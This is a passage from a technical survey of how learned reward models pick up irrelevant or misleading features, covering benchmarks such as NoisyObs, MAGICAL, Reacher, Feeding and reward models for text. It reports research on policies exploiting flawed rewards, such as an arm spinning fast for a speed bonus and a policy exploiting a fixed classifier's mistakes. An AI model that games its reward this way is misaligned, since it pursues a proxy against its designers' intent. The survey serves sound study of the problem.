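where R is the true reward and each z is a noise value. Every z averages zero whatever the agent does, so the optimal policy for R is also optimal for R̂, however large the weights are. The wind in the experiments of Rolland and colleagues was harmless for the same reason.

Noise can still harm training. With a weight of 0.5 on each of the 20 values, it adds random variation with a standard deviation of about 2.2 to every step's reward, which makes a true reward of 1 hard to detect. The noise in each observation is also practically unique, so a large network could memorise individual observations instead of learning where the centre is.

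A reward that depends on the action as well as the observation can also lead an agent that maximises it to follow the noise. For example, it might favour moving left whenever the first noise value is positive. Most of the methods that Freire and colleagues tested learn rewards that depend on both. The policy also receives the noise as input, so it can make mistakes even if the reward is perfect.

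### Cloning, GAIL, AIRL and preference learning

Freire and colleagues tested four main approaches on NoisyObs:

- Behavioural cloning learns to predict the expert's action from each observation and doesn't learn a reward.
- GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner for fooling it.
- AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) also uses a classifier, but builds it around a reward function that can be extracted afterwards.
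- Preference learning follows the method of Christiano and colleagues, with the true reward supplying the answers to the comparisons.

They ran each method with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps and scored the resulting policy on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert. They mostly used default settings and did no tuning.

Cloning was nearly optimal. Freire and colleagues conclude that ordinary supervised learning can be more robust to noise than the other methods and can need less data. The claim about data is hard to assess from this experiment, because they gave the imitation methods as many steps of expert behaviour as they ran for training, about 33,000 episodes. With 500,000 fresh draws, the correlation between a noise value and the expert's action would typically be only about 0.001 by chance. It would be about 0.06 with 256 draws, the number of steps Levine and colleagues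 supplied when they varied the colours in Objectworld.

The grid also suits cloning because it has only 25 cells and the agent starts the test in the same places as in the demonstrations, so it rarely needs to act anywhere unfamiliar. Cloning did much worse on two of the suite's other tasks, which have continuous observations.

Freire and colleagues compared three implementations of GAIL. The one from the Stable Baselines library scored much lower than the others on NoisyObs, but it also scored lower on three tasks where every feature is relevant. In one of these, LargestSum, the learner must identify which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger total. The noise features may therefore explain little of the low score on NoisyObs.

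This gap between programs complicates any comparison of methods, since a reader could easily mistake a weak implementation for a method that can't ignore distractors. One of the other GAIL programs came from the *imitation* library. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) later released a new version of the library, checked its methods against earlier results and wrote automated tests that cover 98 per cent of the code.

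The same library's version of AIRL, with a reward that depends on both state and action, achieved high returns on most of the suite's tasks and varied less between runs than most methods. Preference learning varied widely, with some runs matching the expert and others doing little better than random.

Freire and colleagues also tested two tabular IRL methods, including MaxEnt, but only on tasks with discrete states. These methods list every state and calculate how often the agent visits each one. NoisyObs has 25 underlying cells, but its observations are continuous, so no list could contain them all. A tabular method could run on the cells alone, but then it would have no noise to ignore. NoisyObs therefore can't show how the linear MaxEnt method from Objectworld would handle fresh noise.

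### Why more noise sometimes helped

Freire and colleagues varied the number of noise values from 5 to 500 to test how the amount of noise affects preference learning. They used a larger 7 × 7 grid, 24 seeds and 3 million training steps. The average score was higher with 50 noise values than with 5 or 500, whereas it should have fallen steadily if noise only made the task harder.

With 5 values, scores varied widely between runs. Adding noise reduced this variation but also lowered the best scores. The average score was highest with an intermediate amount of noise, where fewer runs failed badly and the best ones still did fairly well.

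Freire and colleagues suggest that the cause is exploration. The method compares paths that its current policy produces. If the policy becomes too predictable before it has found the centre, the comparisons stop being informative, since two paths that both miss the centre earn the same true reward. Even if the agent reaches the centre by chance, the reward model has no data about that cell and may give it a low score. Training then steers the policy away from the centre, which prevents the comparisons that would correct the mistake. Extra noise makes the agent's behaviour more varied, which may prevent this problem.

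They tested this explanation by changing how the method explores. One version trained the policy more slowly, another took a random action 10 per cent of the time when collecting paths to compare, and a third gave a bonus for situations that rarely appeared in comparisons. All three improved the scores on NoisyObs, which supports the explanation because none was designed to help the reward model ignore noise.

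The number of noise values is an imperfect measure of how badly a method is distracted, because changing that number also changes how the agent explores. Similarly, adding colours to Objectworld can change how often an agent passes anything relevant.

### MAGICAL: changing one property at a time

MAGICAL tests whether a robot can still do a task after something about its surroundings changes (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020, *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*). The robot has a gripper and pushes blocks around a flat simulated world. Each block is a square, circle, pentagon or star, coloured red, green, blue or yellow. Some tasks also have goal regions, which are coloured rectangles on the floor.

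All the demonstrations of a task start from the same arrangement. The trained policy then faces test variants, most of which change one property:

- Colour reassigns the colours of the blocks, or of the goal region in the task that has no blocks.
- Shape reassigns the shapes of the blocks.
- Layout moves the robot, blocks and goal regions to random places, while Jitter moves them only slightly.
- CountPlus changes the number of blocks, along with their shapes, colours and positions.
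- Dynamics makes small changes to the friction and the strength of the robot's motors.

A final variant combines all the changes that apply to the task. Separate variants make it easier to identify the cause of a failure than a single test in a completely new world would.

Colour is irrelevant in four of the eight tasks. In MoveToCorner the robot pushes a block to the opposite corner, and in MoveToRegion it drives into the only goal region. In MakeLine it lines up all the blocks, and in ClusterShape it groups them by shape.

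In the other four tasks, a policy that ignores colour should fail. In MatchRegions, the robot has to push the blocks that match a region's colour into that region. In FindDupe, it has to find a block with the same colour and shape as a sample. In FixColour, it has to remove the one block whose colour doesn't match its region, and in ClusterColour, it has to group blocks by colour. Because the suite includes both kinds of task, a method can't do well on all of it just by ignoring colour.

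Toyer and colleagues chose demonstrations that a person would be unlikely to misunderstand, but the data don't always rule out that the goal depends on colour. Every demonstration of MoveToRegion shows the same region in the same colour, so the data fit "drive to a region of this colour" as well as "drive to the region".

### Scores after the colours change

Toyer and colleagues trained each method five times per task, using 10 human demonstrations each time. The learner received camera images of 96 × 96 pixels, so it also had to learn to recognise blocks, colours and shapes. Scores run from 0, for doing nothing, to 1, for perfect performance. For cloning and GAIL, they were:

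| Task | Colour matters? | Cloning, original colours | Cloning, new colours | GAIL, original colours | GAIL, new colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | No | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| MoveToRegion | No | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| MakeLine | No | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| ClusterShape | No | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| MatchRegions | Yes | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| FindDupe | Yes | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
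| FixColour | Yes | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| ClusterColour | Yes | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The first four tasks test whether a policy ignores an irrelevant colour. Recolouring does not move any objects, so the demonstrated movements would still earn a full score. Yet GAIL's average score on these tasks fell from 0.69 to 0.35, and cloning's fell from 0.68 to 0.49.

Scores fell further in the tasks where colour matters, but recolouring those tasks also changes what the robot has to do. In FixColour, for example, the block that doesn't match its region may be in a different place. Toyer and colleagues found that the robot drove in much the same forward arc on this task wherever it started, which would work only if the right block was in its path.

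New shapes lowered scores less than new colours did. On the seven tasks with blocks, cloning averaged 0.61 in the original arrangement, 0.53 with new shapes and 0.37 with new colours. GAIL averaged 0.68, 0.59 and 0.26. Both methods did even worse when the objects moved, scoring close to zero in the Layout variant of every task that requires pushing blocks.

When the colours changed, the robot often froze or moved in the wrong direction. A network that has only processed images of a red block may fail to recognise a blue one as a block, so these failures don't necessarily show that the robot had inferred a preference for the original colours. A learner that received colour and position as separate numbers, as in Objectworld, would not have this recognition problem.

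A policy can also pass the colour test for the wrong reason. Toyer and colleagues normally used a camera that moves with the robot, but they also tried a fixed view of the whole workspace. On MoveToRegion, GAIL's scores were:

| Camera | Original arrangement | New colour | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves with the robot | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Fixed | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

With the fixed camera, the policy almost always succeeded after the region changed colour, but it almost always failed when the region moved. It had probably learned to drive to one place, regardless of where the region was. This policy would have looked like the better one if only the colour change had been tested.

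### Augmentation and multi-task training

One common way to make a network less sensitive to irrelevant details is augmentation, which means training it on altered copies of the images. Toyer and colleagues shifted and rotated the images slightly, added noise and changed the colours a little. The average scores over all tasks were:

| Method | Original colours | New colours |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all augmentations | 0.64 | 0.39 |
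| Cloning, no shifts or rotations | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Cloning, no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Cloning, trained on all tasks together | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| GAIL, all augmentations | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| GAIL, no augmentation | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| GAIL, trained on all tasks together | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Almost all of the benefit for cloning came from the shifts and rotations. Changing the colours during training did little, even in tasks where colour is irrelevant. However, the changes moved each colour by at most about 9 degrees around the colour wheel, which would turn red into a slightly different red. The experiment didn't test whether training on completely recoloured blocks would have helped.

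GAIL needed augmentation to do well even with the original colours. Augmentation also raised its score on recoloured tasks, but did not make it less dependent on colour. After recolouring, GAIL kept 43 per cent of its original-colour score without augmentation and 38 per cent with it.

Training one network on all eight tasks made the colour scores worse, even though it should have exposed the network to a wider range of colours. On MoveToCorner, cloning's score in the recoloured world fell from 0.96 to 0.73. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the network may have used colour to tell the tasks apart. If so, combining the tasks introduced a new misleading correlation between the colours on screen and the robot's task.

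### When most features are noise

The later paper *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of much more noise on preference learning in five simulated robot tasks. As in NoisyObs, each noise value is a fresh draw from a normal distribution. In Cheetah-run, where a two-legged robot has to run as fast as possible, the input grows from 17 features to 171 when 90 per cent of them are noise.

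The R2N method starts by removing 80 per cent of the connections between the input features and the first layer of the reward network. Every 100 updates, it drops the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where they would change the training error fastest. It prunes the policy's networks in a similar way. Connections should gradually shift from noise features to features that help with prediction.

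Muslimani and colleagues added R2N to PEBBLE, an existing preference learning method, and used the true reward to answer 1,000 comparisons. The final scores on Cheetah-run, where the maximum is 1,000, were:

| Share of features that are noise | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with R2N |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 765 | 710 |
| 20% | 737 | 757 |
| 50% | 678 | 737 |
| 70% | 474 | 598 |
| 90% | 238 | 385 |
| 95% | 109 | 280 |

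Noise lowered the score only slightly until it made up more than half of the input. Above that level, R2N helped considerably, but at 95 per cent noise the score with R2N was still well under half of the noise-free score.

Chance matches in the comparisons can't explain most of this loss. At 90 per cent noise, PEBBLE scored 176 with 100 comparisons and 277 with 10,000. The hundredfold increase in data should have removed most chance matches, but the score was still far below the 765 that PEBBLE achieved with 1,000 comparisons and no noise.

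Another experiment suggests that much of the damage occurred in the policy. Muslimani and colleagues applied R2N's pruning to the reward model and to the policy's networks separately, with 90 per cent noise and 1,000 comparisons:

| Networks with pruning | Final score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 238 |
| Reward model only | 265 |
| Policy networks only | 327 |
| Both | 385 |

Pruning the reward model alone raised the score by 27 points, about as much as the measurement uncertainty. It raised the score by 58 points when the policy could also filter out noise. Pruning the policy networks made a larger difference in both cases. An absolute-value penalty on the reward model's weights left the score almost unchanged at 240.

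Muslimani and colleagues also examined the reward model's connections and found that, after training with R2N, it had more connections to the original features than to the noise. This is more direct evidence than a policy's score, but it can't show that the model found the features that determine the reward, because the true reward in Cheetah-run depends only on forward speed and many of the 17 original features matter mainly for controlling the legs.

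Noise that resembled real data was harder to ignore. In a further test, Muslimani and colleagues drew each noise value from the distribution of one of the robot's real features. R2N and PEBBLE both did worse on Cheetah-run, although R2N kept its lead. On a walking task, R2N no longer did better than PEBBLE. The distractors were still independent, because their values did not depend on what the robot was doing at the time.

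### Mixed and reordered columns

A learner that removes irrelevant features one at a time needs the noise to be in separate columns of the input. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) makes the task harder by drawing fresh noise at every step and mixing it with the robot's state, so that each number the learner receives is a weighted sum of both. For example, if s is a speed and z is noise, the learner might receive s + z and s − z. It can't recover the speed exactly from either column alone, so it has to find the right combination, which here is the average of the two. These experiments use ordinary reinforcement learning, so the learner receives the true reward and doesn't have to infer it.

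*DIDA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) includes a different kind of test, called Shuffle, which reorders the features in the demonstrations but not in the learner's own observations. Suppose the expert runs at a speed of 5 with a joint angle of 0.1. The demonstration might list the angle first, as 0.1 and 5, while the learner's observations list speed first. A learner that matched the numbers by position would aim for a speed of 0.1 and an angle of 5.

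Every feature in this test may be relevant, so the test doesn't measure whether a learner ignores distractors. The misleading property is the order of the columns. GAIL's classifier can use it to separate the expert's data from the learner's even if the learner behaves perfectly, so the learner never gets rewarded for good behaviour. Huang and colleagues argue that GAIL can work with small amounts of added normal noise but not with changes such as reordering.

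DIDA, an imitation method, converts observations into a new set of features before one classifier compares behaviour. A second classifier is trained to detect from these features whether an observation came from the altered demonstrations, and training changes the features until it can't. The first classifier then has to rely on differences in behaviour. In tests on ten simulated tasks with several kinds of noise, DIDA did better than most of the imitation methods it was compared with.

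None of these tests swaps object colours between training and testing to find out what a learned reward depends on. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues did this in 2026 with their size-and-colour experiment.

### Scoring a reward instead of a policy

To test a reward on its own, a researcher has to train a new policy on it in a transfer environment, as Levine and colleagues did in Objectworld. Ovinnikov and colleagues did the same in larger simulated tasks, where they changed how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Policies trained on rewards learned with their penalty earned more true reward than policies trained on rewards learned without it.

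Most of the other tests in this section score a policy that developed alongside the reward, or one that never had a learned reward at all:

| Test | What the learner receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyObs | Demonstrations or comparisons | A cloned policy, or one trained alongside the reward |
| MAGICAL | Demonstrations | The original policy in a changed world |
| Muslimani and colleagues | Comparisons | A policy trained alongside the reward |
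| Huang and colleagues | Altered demonstrations | An imitating policy |
| *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* | The true reward | A policy trained on the true reward |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues | Grouped demonstrations | A new policy trained on the learned reward |

A good policy doesn't guarantee a good reward. When GAIL succeeds, the learner behaves so much like the expert that an ideal classifier can't tell them apart. The classifier then gives every situation the same score, which would be useless for training a new policy. Conversely, a policy can freeze when it encounters a new colour even if the reward it was trained on ignores colour.

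Toyer and colleagues designed MAGICAL to accept either a policy or a reward function, but they ran only the trained policies, 100 times in each variant. Their nearest test of a reward used apprenticeship learning, which fits a reward that is a weighted sum of features. This method scored reasonably well only on MoveToRegion, where its average fell from 0.51 to 0.21 when the region changed colour. The 0.21 is still the score of the original policy, because they did not train a new one in the recoloured world.

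## Distractors that go along with what people prefer

If a distractor correlates with the reward throughout the training data, a learned reward can predict people's judgements almost perfectly and still lead to very poor behaviour. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, and in 2022 they released the first set of benchmarks for studying it. They train a new policy on each learned reward, which most of the tests from 2020 do not. In the simplest task, the learned reward predicted 96.6 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly, but a robot that maximised it succeeded only 10 per cent of the time.

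### Causal confusion in imitation learning

The idea comes from research on copying behaviour directly, without a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two neural networks that learn to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from camera images. One network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded actions well, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. It fails on the road, where the light comes on only after the network has braked. The other network's images leave out the dashboard, so it has to rely on cues such as pedestrians, and it drives better.

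To reproduce the problem, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in five control tasks and games. In Pong, a small number in the corner of the screen showed the last move. Policies with and without the previous action all predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better than the one that didn't, but played worse. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, and some never did.

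They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment, in which one network also received the car's recent path:

| Input | Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 6.5 |
| Image only | 0.989 | 269 | 3.4 |

To fix this, they trained one network that can work with any subset of the features, then tried different subsets in the environment. Subsets that leave out the misleading features earn more reward. In the two tasks with the simplest observations, a few tens of episodes were enough to find the right subset.

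A learned reward can also fail in unfamiliar situations. A copied policy drifts into them through its own small errors, whereas training on a learned reward pushes a policy toward whatever scores highest, which may be a situation where the reward is badly wrong.

### Three robot tasks

Tien and colleagues used three main tasks, all simulated. Their paper lists which inputs affect the true reward and which do not:

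| Task | Goal | Relevant inputs | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Move the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target | 5 | 8 |
| Feeding | Bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth | 19 | 21 |
| Itch Scratching | Scratch a spot on a person's arm | 19 | 23 |

Reacher is the reaching task mentioned earlier. In symbols, its true reward is

R = −‖fingertip − target‖ − ‖action‖²

The relevant inputs are the fingertip's position relative to the target (three numbers) and the forces at the joints (two numbers). The distractors are the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the target's coordinates, and the speeds at which the joints turn.

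These distractors contain information about the task, unlike the random numbers in NoisyObs. The joint angles determine where the fingertip is, so together with the target's coordinates they determine the distance that the reward depends on. They count as distractors only because the learner also receives the fingertip's position relative to the target directly.

To produce training data, Tien and colleagues first trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then recorded runs in which the expert acted at random with a probability between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.2. They compared every possible pair of runs, using the true reward to decide which was better, so n runs gave n(n − 1)/2 comparisons: 780 from 40 runs, 7,140 from 120, and 52,326 from 324. The largest dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because a single ranking of the 324 runs determines the result of all 52,326 comparisons.

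This procedure can also create correlations between the reward and features that don't affect it. The amount of randomness in a run affects both how much reward it earns and how the arm moves, including how fast its joints turn and which positions it passes through.

The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers. After fitting it, Tien and colleagues trained a policy on it for a million steps and measured how much true reward the policy earned.

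### High accuracy and poor behaviour

With 52,326 comparisons, the average results over three runs were:

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| True reward earned by the learned-reward policy | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
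| True reward earned by the true-reward policy | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Learned reward earned by the learned-reward policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the true-reward policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

A policy can do badly because the reward is wrong or because training failed to find behaviour that scores well. The last two rows show that the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one in every task, so a more thorough search would not have helped.

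A fourth task, Half Cheetah, shows the other kind of failure. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 1,237 under the true reward, while the policy trained on the true reward earned 3,447. The learned reward also ranked the first policy lower, scoring it 191 and the second 816. Tien and colleagues concluded that the learned reward was roughly right and that policy training had failed. They attributed the learned reward's accuracy to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the inputs.

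More data helped some tasks much more than others. Between the smallest and largest datasets, success rose from 6 to 60 per cent in Feeding but only from 0 to 1 per cent in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, success rose from 4 to 10 per cent and test accuracy from 93.9 to 96.6 per cent, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

### The spinning arm

In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward folds the arm and spins it as fast as possible. The learned reward had correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below runs that reached the target, but it gave a much higher score to an arm that was both folded and spinning.

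The cause was a slight correlation in the training data between the speed of the joints and the reward. The reward model picked up a small bonus for speed, which made little difference at the speeds in the data. Take an invented learned reward equal to minus the distance from the target plus 0.05 times the speed, and leave out the penalty for force:

| Behaviour | Distance | Speed | True reward | Learned reward |
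|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target | 0.02 | 1 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Folds the arm | 0.30 | 3 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Folds the arm and spins it | 0.30 | 40 | −0.30 | 1.70 |

If the data contain only behaviour like that in the first two rows, this reward ranks it correctly, but a policy that maximises the reward will behave as in the third row.

Tien and colleagues traced the fault with saliency maps, which show how sensitive the reward is to each input. They ran the trained policy once, fed its states and actions through the reward network, and calculated

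∂R / ∂x

for each input x at each time step. A positive value means that a small increase in x would raise the reward. Since a small gradient can have a large effect if the input varies enough, they also mapped how widely each input ranged during the run. The joint speeds had slightly positive gradients and very large ranges.

The maps also showed that the network rewarded an increase in the vertical difference between fingertip and target, when it should have rewarded a decrease. It rewarded force at one of the joints too, although the true reward penalises force at both.

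A saliency map is more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), the source of the method, recommends testing the explanations with hand-made inputs. In Reacher, one could take a recorded state, change only the speed, and check whether the score rises.

### Removing the distractors

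In a more direct test, Tien and colleagues removed Reacher's distractors step by step and retrained the reward model on the dataset of 7,140 comparisons. Performance improved almost linearly as the number of distractors fell and was far better with none left. Validation and test accuracy also rose slightly, so the data must have contained some evidence that these features were irrelevant.

The linear trend is a little surprising because one might expect most of the benefit to come from removing the two joint speeds, the only distractors that can go far beyond their values in the data. The sines and cosines always stay between −1 and 1, and the arm can't move the target. The other distractors apparently also did harm, perhaps by giving the network more ways to fit the particular runs it was trained on.

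Removing distractors generally helped in the other tasks too, but it didn't solve Itch Scratching. To scratch, the robot has to touch the right spot, move a minimum distance from the last point of contact and keep its force below a limit. The reward model received all the necessary measurements and still failed to learn this rule, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched. They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a run instead of the true rule, which combines many features that matter only in certain contexts.

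### A relevant feature with the wrong sign

Removing distractors brought no apparent benefit in Feeding, where the main misleading feature was relevant to the true reward. That reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the input gives a signed difference, x, which is negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, where moving closer always increased x, and the network learned to reward a higher x everywhere, even behind the mouth.

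In a simplified version with distances in centimetres, the true reward is minus the distance and the learned reward is x itself:

| Position of the spoon | x | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far in front of the face | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Close to the mouth | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | 15 | −15 | 15 |

The two rewards agree exactly until the spoon passes the mouth. The policy in the experiment moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The saliency map showed a nearly constant positive gradient for this input, but a correct reward's gradient would become negative once the spoon passed the mouth.

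A learner could therefore identify exactly which features are relevant and still make this mistake. To avoid it, the learner needs data from behind the head, or an input that gives the distance without its sign. Itch Scratching had the same problem in another direction, along with a misplaced bonus for moving two of the arm's joints.

Feeding may also be an imperfect test of removing distractors. The paper lists the spoon's position as a distractor, but the formula for the true reward uses it, probably to calculate how fast the spoon is moving. Removing the position may therefore have taken away information the learner needed.

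### Why test accuracy misses the fault

Test accuracy is averaged over comparisons from the same source as the training data. In Reacher, the 1,770 test comparisons involve 60 new runs by the same noisy expert. If the arm never spins fast in those runs, the learned reward for fast spinning could take any value without changing any test answer. This is the same problem as in the large-red-box example, except that here the optimiser searches for cases like the small red box.

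A few informative comparisons barely change the overall accuracy, as with an imperfect match between size and colour. In several experiments, rewards with higher validation accuracy produced worse policies. One group of rewards reached 99.5 per cent accuracy but produced worse policies than rewards that had learned from less data and reached 98.5 per cent.

Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one is more informative, provided the comparison includes the right situations. Tien and colleagues did this with EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), a measure from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). EPIC gives a distance between 0 and 1 and does not require training a policy.

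EPIC has two steps. The first removes differences that can't affect the best behaviour, namely the potentials described earlier. It replaces each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. If someone adds a potential to the reward, the extra terms cancel it. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance:

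distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

Two rewards have a distance of 0 if they are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

The correlation depends on a coverage distribution, which is the set of situations used for the comparison and how often each occurs. In the simplified Feeding example, the distance is 0 if the spoon is always in front of the face. If the spoon is equally likely to be anywhere within 20 centimetres on either side of the mouth, the distance is 0.71.

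Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose:

loss ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the policies do. At every time step, K times the probability of each transition under the coverage distribution must be at least its probability under either reward's optimal policy. If a policy has a 50 per cent chance of making a transition that has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the coverage distribution, K must be at least 5,000 and the limit is unlikely to be useful. If the coverage distribution omits the transition, there is no guarantee.

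This dependence let Tien and colleagues show where the learned rewards went wrong. They calculated EPIC once with situations from the reward's training data and once with situations that arose while a policy was learning from it. For two sizes of reward network, the distances from the true reward were:

| Reward network | Training data | Policy learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers (128 and 64 nodes) | 0.233 | 0.598 |
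| Three layers (256 nodes each) | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward on the training data, with a correlation of about 0.91, but the correlation was about zero in the situations the policy encountered.

EPIC also has weaknesses. Its first step combines states at random, including states that could never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this means evaluating a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are unreliable. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of this type is sound. Roughly, this means a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst returns achievable in the environment.

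Tien and colleagues also measured how far the policy had moved from the reward's training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish 50 runs of the policy from 50 runs in the training data, then used its outputs to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to distinguish. In Itch Scratching, removing the distractors reduced the estimate from 18.7 to 8.6. In Feeding, where removal did not improve performance, the estimate rose from 4.7 to 7.0.

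### Noisy answers, larger networks and missing features

Mistakes in the comparisons made distractors more harmful. In one experiment, Tien and colleagues replaced the perfect judge with one that follows the Bradley-Terry model and so sometimes chooses the worse run. Less than 3 per cent of the answers were wrong and test accuracy stayed high, but performance fell sharply. In Feeding, the mistakes raised the KL divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors present, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

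In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward on the training data than the reward learned from perfect answers (an EPIC distance of 0.136 versus 0.165), but farther from it on the situations that arose during policy learning (0.164 versus 0.130). The differences were small, but they followed the same pattern as the EPIC distances for larger networks.

Larger reward networks didn't reliably help. Performance improved steadily with size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, it improved at first and then fell below that of the smallest network.

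A learner can also rely on distractors in place of relevant features it lacks. In another Feeding experiment, the reward model received no information about the food. It gave more weight to the spoon's distance from the mouth and to an irrelevant feature, one of the robot's joint angles. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts, compared with 97 per cent when the reward model had information about the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to carry out the task.

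### Collecting better comparisons

Tien and colleagues tried penalising policies for leaving the training data, since misidentified rewards drive them away from it, but performance got worse. The penalty, tested at several strengths, lowered the learned reward in proportion to the classifier's estimate of the KL divergence. The classifier was fixed in advance, and the policy apparently learned to exploit its mistakes as well as the reward's.

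Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons during training. After each round, they recorded ten runs of the current policy, compared them with each other and with the earlier runs, and updated the reward. This should train the reward model to give spinning a low reward, but the policies still performed poorly after 50 rounds. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

Choosing the comparisons more carefully had some success in simpler worlds. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six gridworld tasks called Confusing Minigrid. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Most of the recorded runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. In the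 other three, the goal has its usual position or colour in 90 per cent of training worlds but may have a different one in the test.

Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of runs. It looks for the run whose place in the ranking would reveal most about the reward, then asks for comparisons until it knows where that run belongs. It can then infer further comparisons from the ranking. With the same total number of questions, the average true rewards over five runs were:

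| Task | Misleading feature | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Still water | 12.9 | 18.1 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Still water | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.7 | 17.7 |
| Lava-Position | Usual position of the goal | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Fetch | Usual colour of the key | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Go to Door | Usual wall for the door | 1.6 | 1.7 |

These averages combine runs that learned the right goal with runs that learned the misleading one. In a larger test with 25 runs, ordinary preference learning failed six times and IMPEC failed twice. The evidence for an improvement is fairly weak, since only the difference in Lava-Position was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

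Chen and colleagues also gave the ordinary method more data. It still sometimes failed with six times as many comparisons as IMPEC started with. With ten times as many, its results became as consistent as IMPEC's, as expected when the correlations are imperfect.

### Irrelevant features of text

Developers of language models train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of written responses, then train the language model on the reward model's scores. Because the true reward is unknown, researchers have to decide for themselves which features of a response shouldn't matter.

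Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons intended to make models helpful and harmless. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to label each text for 19 features. Two were the targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted the equation

score = α + β₁f₁ + … + β₁₉f₁₉ + error

where each f is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α allows for differences between prompts. Each β estimates how many points a feature adds to the score when the other labelled features stay the same.

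The effect of harmlessness was −0.85 in an earlier reward model that hadn't trained on this dataset and 2.09 in one that had. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The remaining bonus for eloquence isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may like eloquent answers. It could also reflect some quality that the labels don't cover.

Changing the style of a text while keeping its meaning is a better test. Revel and colleagues used another language model to rewrite 1 per cent of the pairs, and analysed only those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74 to 71 per cent. The odds of a new disagreement were 13 per cent higher when the preferred text became less positive in tone and 12 per cent higher when the rejected text became more positive. Changes in eloquence had no statistically significant effect.

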